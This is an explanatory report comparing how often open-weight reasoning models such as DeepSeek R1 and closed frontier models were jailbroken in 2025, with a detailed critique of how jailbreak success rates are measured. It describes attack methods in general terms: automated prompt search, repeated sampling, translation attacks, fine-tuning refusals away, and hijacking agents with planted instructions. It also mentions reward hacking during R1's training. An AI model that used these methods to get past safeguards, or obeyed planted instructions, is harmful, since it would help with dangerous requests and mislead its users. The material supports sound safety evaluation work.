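# Why open reasoning models proved easier to jailbreak than closed frontier models

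## Open weights, safeguards and how jailbreaks are measured

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks succeed far more often on some models than on others, and in 2025 the difference seemed to correlate with how developers released their models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. Soon afterwards the American networking company Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1 with an automated attack and got a compliant answer to every one, while o1 blocked most attacks.

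There are several competing explanations for why open reasoning models proved easier to jailbreak. DeepSeek may have done too little safety training, or its reasoning training may have made its models less likely to refuse. Closed models may have resisted more attacks because their developers ran filters on their servers. Developers of open models may also have wanted them to refuse less.

### How a reasoning model is made

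Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual stages of training in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The first stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, including some that a malicious user would want. Pre-training does not teach the model which requests to refuse.

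Safety post-training, a later stage of training, teaches a model which requests to refuse and how. Its main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training rewards the kind they rated well. Developers also use adversarial training, where they write jailbreaks themselves and train the model to handle them. They need concrete examples of a failure before they can train against it, which leads to what Bengio and colleagues describe as a game of cat and mouse, with attackers finding new inputs and developers patching them.

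Capability reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in fields such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Unless the developer adds a term for it, the reward does not account for whether the model should have answered at all. Safety post-training and capability reinforcement learning adjust the same weights, so gains from one can in principle disturb the other.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before its final answer. In this intermediate text, the model breaks a problem into steps and tries or drops different approaches. This uses more computing power per question but brings large gains on hard problems. Some services show the chain of thought to users and others hide it. This matters for safety because harmful details can appear in the chain of thought as well as in the answer.

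### Where a refusal can come from

When a user asks a well-defended closed service how to purify a restricted chemical, the request first goes to an input classifier, a separate model that labels incoming text as harmful or harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the closed Claude models, built one. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and restricted topics in plain language (explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, acquiring restricted chemicals is not), had a language model generate training examples from the list, and fine-tuned another language model on them. They also trained the classifier to catch inputs that try to agree on a code with the model, because a later check could miss coded answers.

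If the input passes, it reaches the model itself, which may refuse because of its safety post-training. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier checks the answer as it is generated. In Anthropic's design, the classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer once the estimate crosses a threshold. It has to do this quickly. During Anthropic's test of the system, an implementation fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text, and one participant's report looked for a while like a jailbreak of the whole system. Because some answers look harmless without the question, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces the separate checks with a classifier that judges the answer together with the conversation.

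The last layer of safeguards applies to accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on safeguards for its Astra model, lists offline detection of misuse and the disruption of threats alongside trained refusals and classifiers. For accounts it rates as higher risk, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and uses more context in its monitoring. A provider can also close an account.

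*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are refusals stored in the model's parameters, from system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors that run around the model on a server. An outside tester of a closed service often sees only a refusal and can't always tell which kind of safeguard produced it.

Now suppose the same user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, which is known as self-hosting. The request goes straight to the model and the answer comes straight back. There is no classifier on either side unless the user installs one, and no account to suspend. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, point out that the developer cannot impose such controls from outside, because the person asking has direct access to the weights. Nor can it recall a model after release, or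 make users adopt a repaired version. Everything that stands between the request and a harmful answer therefore has to be in the parameters already. (An open-weight model can have filters around it when a company offers it as a hosted service, as DeepSeek does with its own, so the place where a tester ran the model is worth checking in any comparison.)

An attacker who holds the weights can also change them. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, removed refusals by further training on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and they describe a technique that alters the weights without training. Refusals can even weaken by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless data. Ordinary users of closed models can do none of this. But changing the weights does little to explain the results of 2025, since it works on open-weight models from careful and careless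 developers alike, and Cisco's test left R1's weights unchanged. The narrower question here is why unmodified open models gave way to prompts that closed ones resisted.

### Coverage and robustness

A model can fail a jailbreak test because the attack overcomes its refusals or because it would have answered the harmful requests anyway, and the two problems call for different remedies. In an invented example, two models each answer 30 of 100 harmful requests under attack, so they get the same score. When the same requests are made without a jailbreak, the first model still answers 28 of those 30, and the second answers none.

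The first model refused 72 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly, and the attack broke 2 of those refusals, or about 3%. The second model refused all 100, and the attack broke 30 of those refusals. The first model's weakness is coverage, the share of harmful requests a model refuses when asked plainly. The second has full coverage but weaker robustness, which is how well those refusals hold against a jailbreak. More training against jailbreaks would help the second model but do almost nothing for the first.

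Low coverage may be deliberate. Every developer has a refusal policy, which sets out the requests its model should decline, and some of the 28 requests may fall outside it. A developer that wanted the model to refuse those requests but trained it poorly to do so would get the same score, though the kind of request often hints at which explanation is right.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open-weight models on 50 harmful requests, using another language model as the grader. Vicuna-7B answered 24% of the plain requests and Qwen3-8B answered none. Under an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to append to the request, the figures rose to 34% and 28%. One run of 50 requests is too little to rank the two models under attack, but the 24-point gap on plain requests is harder to attribute to chance. That gap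 depends on the grader, however, since a trained classifier in the same study put Vicuna-7B's figure for plain requests at only 4%.

### How an attack success rate is built

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a compliant answer, under the test's own rules. In the common version the tester allows up to K answers per request and counts the request as a success if any one of them passes:

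attack success rate = (requests with at least one successful answer out of K) ÷ (all requests in the set)

The number depends on the set of requests, the attack, the size of K, and the grader that decides what counts as a successful answer.

The requests in Cisco's test came from HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues built because earlier teams had each used a different set of requests. It contains 400 text requests in seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Another 110 requests come with images. The team summarised the usage policies of four American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI) and wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. A hundred of the 400 text requests are to reproduce copyrighted material. A model that has not been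 trained to refuse these could therefore score up to 25 percentage points worse before anyone attempts a jailbreak, regardless of how it handles requests about weapons or hacking.

Other sets of test requests have worse problems. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Several models had answered these 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in the political activities category.

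The number of tries can affect a jailbreak's measured success rate as much as the attack itself. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same request may be refused once and answered on a later try. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31% on the same model. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the older one had a single answer.

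Repeating a request is a strong attack by itself. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 2-7B each of 50 requests once, in plain words, it answered none. After they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, the language-model grader found a harmful answer to half of them, and one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The share of requests that get a harmful answer therefore also depends on how many times the tester asks each one.

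The measured success rate of a jailbreak also depends on the grader. The crudest grader looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues graded an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, this method gave a success rate of 96.0% across three models. A language-model grader instructed to check whether the answer was specific and convincing gave 2.7%. Many of the supposed successes were useless. In 31 of 50 answers that they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could also shift a rate by up to 30% under the phrase-matching method, and they standardized it at 512 tokens.

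Using the same grader for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply with half the requests, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model, it recognises 90% of the successful jailbreaks but wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so it reports a success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so it reports 46%. The two models are equally vulnerable, but their reported rates differ by 14 points. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of staying safe for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

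A 60% jailbreak rate from one laboratory and a 40% rate from another do not show that the first model is weaker. Cisco's test, which included R1 and o1, is a typical example of how much a published figure can establish. Cisco drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench's 400, a sample that would on average include about a dozen on copyright. It ran one automated jailbreaking algorithm with the models' temperature set to zero, and combined automatic detection of refusals with human checks. In its post, Cisco did not report a limit on attempts per request or how often the models complied with the same requests asked plainly. Comparing R1 with o1 within this test is much more informative than comparing either figure with another laboratory's. However, the comparison cannot by itself separate coverage (which requests a model refuses when asked plainly) from robustness (how well those refusals withstand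 attack), or o1's trained refusals from any filters on OpenAI's servers.

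## The gap as measured in 2025

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published their test of R1 on 31 January 2025, within two weeks of the model's release. The Cisco researchers came from Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. The team ran the same procedure on five other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were closed chat models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was an open-weight model without reasoning training. OpenAI's o1-preview, the early version of o1 released in September 2024, was the only reasoning model besides R1.

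For each of the 50 requests, an automated algorithm searched for a jailbreak. The researchers said it went beyond their earlier method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which one language model writes jailbreaks, drops the weak ones and refines the rest, but they left the details to a later post. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses its most likely next word, so the same prompt gets the same answer and an attacker has to change the wording to get a different one. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request even if that sum covered R1 alone, so an amateur could afford the same attack.

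Cisco stated R1's 100% attack success rate in its text and put the other models' rates in a chart. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm, but security experts claim* (2025) transcribed the chart as 96% for Llama, 86% for GPT-4o, 64% for Gemini and 26% for o1-preview. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, also reported that o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time.

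Press accounts differ on the attack success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ITPro also gave it 26%, while SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* put the lowest rate among the models other than R1 and o1 at 36%. ITPro's breakdown supports the higher number. It reports that the attack worked on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and an average of 26.24% in the other categories, so a total of 26% would not account for the cybercrime failures. If eight of the 50 requests were about cybercrime, the attack worked on seven of those and about eleven of the other 42, for a total of 18, or 36%.

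### What a sample of 50 can distinguish

Another random draw of 50 requests would have given somewhat different rates. For a measured rate p on n requests, the usual estimate of the sampling error is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error for o1-preview is √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 50), or about 6 percentage points, so the customary 95% margin is about 12 points either way. For R1's result of 100%, the same formula gives an error of zero. That result is still uncertain, because a model that complies with 94% of all such requests would comply with 50 out of 50 about one time in twenty. The table therefore uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that still works near 0% and 100%.

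| Model | Weights | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | closed | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | closed | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

R1 was the only model to fail every test, as the headline said, but Llama failed only two fewer. Cisco's description implies that all six models faced the same 50 requests. If so, and if R1 and Llama were equally vulnerable, each of the two requests that separated them would be as likely to favour one as the other, and both would favour the same model half the time. The sample therefore gives almost no reason to think that R1 was weaker than Llama.

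The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is better supported. R1 complied with every request, including the seven that GPT-4o did not. If the two models were equally vulnerable, seven differences would all fall on the same side only about once in 64 times. Still, GPT-4o, a closed model from a leading developer, complied with 43 of the 50 requests for an attacker spending less than $50. OpenAI's two models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were 60 points apart, not much less than the 74 points between R1 and o1-preview.

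The results for single categories rest on even less data. ITPro reported that R1 was equally vulnerable in every category, but 50 requests spread over seven categories leave about seven in each. A model that complies with 69% of cybercrime requests would still comply with all of a sample of eight about one time in twenty. Cisco's later test of 15 closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, used 2,006 single-turn prompts per model, which reduces the margin of error around a 26% rate to about 2 points.

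The January test showed a very large difference between R1 and two closed models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was the only open reasoning model tested, so the result could not show anything about open reasoning models as a class. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a product for testing and protecting AI systems and used the post to advise companies to buy third-party guardrails. It also blamed DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, which the test did not examine. Other teams' measurements therefore matter more than usual here.

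### The same gap under other attacks

Later that year, the American government made its own measurement through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reported results for three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). Under "a common jailbreaking technique", R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST called R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, which implies that the original R1 and V3.1 did no better.

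The announcement doesn't give the number of requests, the name of the jailbreak technique, or the grading method. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests, the 95% intervals would be about 84–98% for R1-0528 and 3–19% for the American models, which are far from overlapping. The unnamed technique is a bigger problem, because an attack that happens to suit one family of models can exaggerate its weakness compared with the others. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported compliance rates of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models under publicly available jailbreak prompts, with answers that included phishing material and steps for making malware. The DeepSeek range does not include NIST's 94%, so the article may describe a different breakdown of the results. NIST's figure is more reliable.

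How CAISI accessed the models also affects the comparison. Ticong wrote that it ran all of them from local copies of the weights. That may be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but it cannot be true of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose developers do not release weights. For a 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4, CAISI did run the weights itself on cloud hardware. If it did the same in 2025, the DeepSeek models ran without external filters, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 ran with whatever filters their developers had installed.

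CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and a hijacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads, so the user may be innocent. Agents built on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on American frontier models, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. Hijacking is a different failure from a jailbreak, and the 94% figure does not include it.

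President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and the announcement of the results quoted the Commerce Secretary's statement that "American AI dominates". CAISI itself cautioned that the results were preliminary, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted. Neither the political context nor this caution makes the 94% figure wrong, but a result from a team with different loyalties would help to check it.

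The FlagEval group at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence worked with Peking University on *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which compares more than twenty models, mostly on reasoning problems, and includes a section on safety. For its jailbreak test, the group had language models write new prompts using tactics from a published collection. A classifier then removed prompts that had strayed off topic, and another language model removed those that carried little risk, which left 96. Every model received the same 96 prompts, so unlike Cisco's algorithm, this attack could not adjust its wording to each model.

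The group graded the answers with StrongREJECT, a scoring method that gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two values run from 0 to 1. The method therefore gives little credit to vague or useless answers. Every published figure corresponds to a whole number of the 96 prompts, so readers can treat them as ordinary success rates.

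R1-0528 scored 39.6% (38 of the 96 prompts) and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.0%. The 95% intervals are about 30–50% and 0–4%, so chance does not explain the gap. A Chinese academic group thus found a gap in the same direction as Cisco and the American government did.

The measured size of the gap varied between evaluations, so no single number represents DeepSeek's jailbreak rate. CAISI measured a rate of 94% for R1-0528, while FlagEval measured 39.6% for the same model. They also ranked DeepSeek's models differently. CAISI rated R1-0528 the most secure of the three, but V3.1 did better in FlagEval's test, at 34.4%, or 25.0% with its reasoning mode on.

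### Plain requests and the exceptions

The FlagEval group also tested the models on harmful requests without a jailbreak. It used language models to write new requests modelled on six of HarmBench's seven categories, leaving out copyright, then checked them by hand and kept 20 per category. The table shows how some of the models did on these 120 plain requests and on the 96 jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
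|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | DeepSeek | open | 30.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | Alibaba | open | 30.0% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Microsoft | open | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b (high effort) | OpenAI | open | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | closed | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | OpenAI | closed | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | closed | 26.7% | 30.2% |
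| Grok-3-mini | xAI | closed | 50.0% | 76.0% |

R1-0528 gave harmful answers to 36 of the 120 requests made without a jailbreak. It answered 75% of the cybercrime requests and 40% of those on chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but none of the harassment requests. At least part of DeepSeek's weakness was therefore that the model had not learned to refuse some kinds of harmful request, rather than that its refusals were easy to bypass.

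Subtracting the plain figure from the jailbreak figure doesn't show how much the attack added, because the two sets contained different requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus did worse on the plain requests than on the jailbreaks, possibly because the jailbreak prompts asked for more obviously dangerous things or because some models recognised the tactics. Either way, a score of zero on 96 fixed prompts is weaker evidence of robustness than a low score against an algorithm that keeps rewriting its attack.

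*FlagEval Findings Report* also used GPT-4.1-mini to read the models' reasoning on the plain harmful requests. GPT-4.1-mini judged that R1's chain of thought showed awareness that the request was controversial in every case, but that 31.9% of R1's answers had enough detail to help with a potentially harmful activity. Failure to notice the problem is therefore an unlikely explanation for why R1 answered. Its training may never have firmly connected recognising such a request to refusing it, or its developer may have decided to allow the answer. The result depends on one small model's reading of the reasoning.

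The table shows important exceptions to the average. Two open-weight reasoning models from American companies, gpt-oss-120b and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisted nearly every jailbreak prompt. Among closed models, xAI's Grok-3-mini was jailbroken more often than any DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 10 points of R1-0528. The FlagEval group concluded only that current open-weight reasoning models "may tend to" be more vulnerable.

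Its own data support that caution. With reasoning switched on, the seven open-weight models in the test averaged about 22% on the jailbreak prompts and the ten closed ones about 17%, excluding Gemini 3 Pro, which the group added later. Five of the closed models, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, scored exactly zero, while the median open-weight score was about 18%. With so few models, one or two choices about what to include would move the averages by several points.

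The gap to explain is therefore narrower than one between open and closed models in general. Reasoning models from DeepSeek, and some from Alibaba, were jailbroken far more often than those from OpenAI and Anthropic. The gap was 74 points between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test, 86 points in CAISI's, and about 40 points between R1-0528 and Claude Sonnet 4 in FlagEval's. The three teams used different requests, attacks and graders, and had different interests in the outcome, so a shared error seems unlikely to explain all three results.

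### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

None of the three tests measured closed models separately from the filters around them. The FlagEval group reached most models through their developers' official services, so its results include the effects of any filters there. It reached DeepSeek's models through both the official service and third-party hosts, because DeepSeek had withdrawn the older models from its own service when V3.1 came out. The prompts sent to R1-0528 may therefore have passed through different safeguards, or none, depending on the host.

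Neither CAISI's announcement nor Cisco's post gave a baseline rate for the same requests without a jailbreak. FlagEval's figures show that this baseline could have been high. If R1 would have answered a third of Cisco's 50 requests anyway, the algorithm had to overcome refusals on only the other two thirds, and its 100% success rate would be weaker evidence of how easily R1's refusals broke.

No team checked the requests against DeepSeek's own rules on what its models should decline. FlagEval modelled its plain requests on HarmBench's, which reflect American companies' policies. This hardly matters for requests about nerve agents, which no large developer is likely to permit. It matters more for misinformation, where developers could reasonably set different limits. R1-0528 answered 35% of FlagEval's plain requests in that category.

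The largest difficulty is that the models differ in almost everything. R1 and o1-preview came from companies in different countries, which had different budgets, used different training data and probably did different amounts of safety post-training. Only one of the companies released its model's weights. Any one of these differences could produce a gap of 74 points, and a larger sample would only measure their combined effect more precisely. Separating their effects requires comparing models that are nearly identical, such as the same model before and after its reasoning training, or the same weights with and without a filter.

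## The view that too little safety training was done

The simplest explanation for R1's results is that DeepSeek did too little to teach it which requests to refuse. Cisco's researchers contrasted R1's reported training cost of about $6 million with the billions that companies like OpenAI spend, and suggested that DeepSeek's cheaper methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods they listed were reinforcement learning, self-evaluation through chains of thought, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers.

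Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, offered a similar explanation without mentioning money. They tested R1 on 200 plain requests from HarmBench, leaving out the copyright category, and 30.0% of its answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% for Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller open-weight model from Google. They called R1's result unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training". Their own account of how DeepSeek made R1 includes safety training in the last stage, so their explanation depends on that training not having been extensive, and they had no measure of how much R1 received.

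A commenter on Cisco's post objected that "compromised" implies the training methods damaged R1's safety, when DeepSeek may simply have put little emphasis on safety. The objection is a good one because different evidence would support each explanation. If reasoning training did the damage, the model should have refused more harmful requests before that training than after it. If DeepSeek did too little safety training, its published account of the training should suggest this, and more safety training should help.

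### What DeepSeek and OpenAI disclose

The version of DeepSeek's paper that describes R1's training in most detail includes test results from April 2025, so Cisco's team could not have read it in January. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by rewarding it for correct and properly formatted answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and code. For R1 itself, it started with a few thousand worked examples in a more readable style and did another round of reinforcement learning. It then went back to the base model and trained it on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them mathematics and code. The rest included writing, factual questions and translation. Some came from the training data for DeepSeek's earlier chat model, V3, and that data may have included refusals.

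DeepSeek's researchers describe a reward for safety only in the last stage of training, which consisted of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. They had collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and used them to train a separate model that scores answers. This model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, whereas the reward for helpfulness was based only on the final summary. DeepSeek therefore had plenty of labelled safety data and took the risk of harmful chains of thought into account.

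It seems to have used this reward sparingly, however. The reinforcement learning data contained 12,000 questions meant to test harmlessness, about 8% of the total, and the rewards for safety and helpfulness applied only in the last 400 steps. In the previous round of reinforcement learning each step used 32 questions, and DeepSeek kept most of that round's settings. If it kept this one too, the number of questions of every kind in those steps was

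400 steps × 32 questions = 12,800

If the harmlessness questions appeared in proportion to their share of the data, DeepSeek trained R1 on only about 1,000 of them, with 16 attempts at each. The number could be several times higher if DeepSeek weighted the final training steps towards general questions.

Guo and colleagues say they stopped after 400 steps to avoid reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. They found that this could happen to R1 with more training on rewards from a model. In their example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while R1's performance on programming problems fell. They do not report the same problem with the safety reward, but both rewards were used in the same stage, so limiting training on one limited training on the other.

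The resulting model refused many harmful requests but far from all. DeepSeek rated R1's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks could make it produce dangerous content. R1 scored 95% to 98% on five of six public safety benchmarks, close to other developers' models. On the sixth, HarmBench, only 35% of its responses were safe when DeepSeek's filter was off. DeepSeek attributed this to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, but Marjanović and colleagues excluded those and still found that R1 gave harmful answers to 30% of plain requests.

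OpenAI took a different approach with its o-series of reasoning models. In December 2024, a month before R1 came out, it described a method called deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall a written safety policy and reason about it in its chain of thought before answering. Ordinary safety training shows a model many good and bad answers and leaves it to work out the rule behind them. OpenAI has not released the data it used, but Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a public dataset on the same principle. The main steps were as follows:

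1. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories of harm, such as privacy or illegal behaviour, with an objective and rules for responding. They based these on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.
2. They had GPT-4o sort harmful requests into these categories. They then gave each request to R1 together with the matching policy, and R1 wrote a chain of thought that applied the policy, followed by an answer.
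3. GPT-4o scored each result for safety, for use of the relevant rules only, and for sound reasoning. They discarded anything that got less than full marks on all three.
4. They trained other models on the requests, chains of thought and answers, without the policy text. Since the policy no longer appears in the prompt, the model has to learn to bring up the rules by itself.

OpenAI follows a supervised stage of this kind with reinforcement learning that rewards answers that follow the policy. Wang and colleagues describe OpenAI's process as expensive, but the company has not said what it cost.

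Neither DeepSeek nor any other leading developer has published a safety budget that would allow a comparison. DeepSeek came closest by publishing the computing cost of R1, which was $294,000 on top of the base model. That total was made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for the supervised training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek gave no separate figure for safety, and the total leaves out staff and the labelling of those 106,000 answers.

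Cisco's claim about money is therefore an inference from a low total cost and a high jailbreak rate. Cisco's own results weaken that inference, because Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o also complied with most of the requests, even though Meta and OpenAI had far larger budgets than DeepSeek. A large budget evidently did not guarantee strong refusals, though a small one could still have made them less likely.

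### Adding safety training to open reasoning models

If R1 lacked safety training, giving it more should make it refuse more. Several teams tried this in early 2025, though on R1's smaller distilled versions, which take much less compute to train. These are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek retrained on the 800,000 examples described above. They have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. They never went through R1's final training stage, so they did not receive its safety reward.

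Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, created what they believed was the first safety training dataset written as long chains of thought. They took 50,000 instructions from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts modelled on real users' tactics, and had the 70-billion-parameter distilled model answer each one five times. They then checked the answers with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, and kept the 40,000 instructions whose five answers all passed, along with one answer to each.

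A second dataset pairs the same instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model that does not write out long chains of thought. Comparing the two shows how much the form of the training examples matters.

Wang and colleagues used far fewer examples. They started with about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 sources, removed duplicates to leave 41,000, and kept the 2,368 to which GPT-4o gave full marks. They then chose 1,000 of these, balancing categories and sources.

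Both teams tested the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on StrongREJECT's plain harmful requests and on 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, and graded the answers with Llama Guard. The model performed almost identically in the two studies before the extra training, so the results are reasonably comparable. The table gives the share of answers marked unsafe before and after that training.

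| Added training | Examples | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | Reasoning ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 | 63.6% → 46.6% | 50.4% → 38.8% | coding test: 39.3% → 39.6% |
| Same instructions, GPT-3.5 answers | 40,000 | 63.6% → 4.8% | 50.4% → 3.2% | coding test: 39.3% → 14.5% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 63.9% → 1.0% | 50.0% → 12.4% | average of five tests: 60.4% → 57.4% |

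SafeChain preserved the model's reasoning, but after training on 40,000 examples, the model still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the plain requests. Training on the GPT-3.5 answers nearly eliminated unsafe responses, but the model's score on a coding benchmark fell by almost two thirds. Those answers had no long chains of thought, so training on them probably taught the model to reason less in general.

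In 2025, Huang and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology found that safety training after a model had learned to reason made it safer but worse at reasoning, a loss they named the "safety tax". This loss would give any developer competing on mathematics and coding benchmarks a reason to do less safety training, whatever its budget.

STAR-1 suggests that safety training can cause little loss of reasoning ability. Across five distilled models, its dataset raised the average share of safe answers by 40 percentage points and lowered reasoning scores by an average of 1.1 points. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table lost three points, more than most. The dataset was more effective than one 40 times larger, apparently because its examples showed how to reason from a policy to a decision and the team discarded nearly all of its candidate examples.

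*RealSafe-R1* (2025) is a second case of strong safety gains with little apparent loss of capability. The project trained distilled models on 15,000 examples in which R1 had reasoned its way to a refusal. On StrongREJECT's plain requests, *RealSafe-R1* reports a harmfulness score of 0.00 for its 8-billion-parameter model, against 0.19 for the same model with SafeChain's training. Its model also scored slightly higher than the SafeChain version on a 500-problem mathematics test, 91.73 against 90.07.

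However, the RealSafe models also refused substantially more harmless requests than DeepSeek's versions when the project tested them on XSTest, which includes safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Mathematics and coding tests do not measure this problem because their questions are plainly harmless. Llama Guard would give a perfect safety score to a model that refused everything, so gains in safe answers overstate the improvement unless the tester also counts wrongly refused questions.

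The grader also introduces some error. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama Guard with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models, and it agreed with them 88% of the time, compared with 70% for matching refusal phrases. An error rate of 12% is too small to explain a drop from 64% to 1%. It could matter more for SafeChain's smaller gains, because Jiang's team used Llama Guard both to choose the training examples and to grade the results, so the model may have partly learned to give answers that Llama Guard accepts. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their examples with GPT-4o.

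### Priority or money

Computing costs are very unlikely to have prevented DeepSeek from doing more safety training. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 in 45 minutes on eight graphics processors, or six processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for much more powerful chips, that comes to $12. Training the full R1 would cost far more per example, but STAR-1's 1,000 examples are about one eight-hundredth of the number DeepSeek used in its supervised stage, and DeepSeek had already paid for 106,000 safety labels.

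DeepSeek's priorities are a more likely explanation than a shortage of money. The company limited the stage with the safety reward to protect the model's other abilities, and it released R1 before outside researchers had published ways to add safety training without much loss of reasoning ability. SafeChain appeared in February 2025 and the other two projects in April. OpenAI's description of deliberative alignment was already public, but using it would have meant writing a policy, generating examples and testing the results while competitors were releasing their own reasoning models. DeepSeek has not explained how it weighed these things, so this explanation is also an inference, but it fits the company's published training schedule better.

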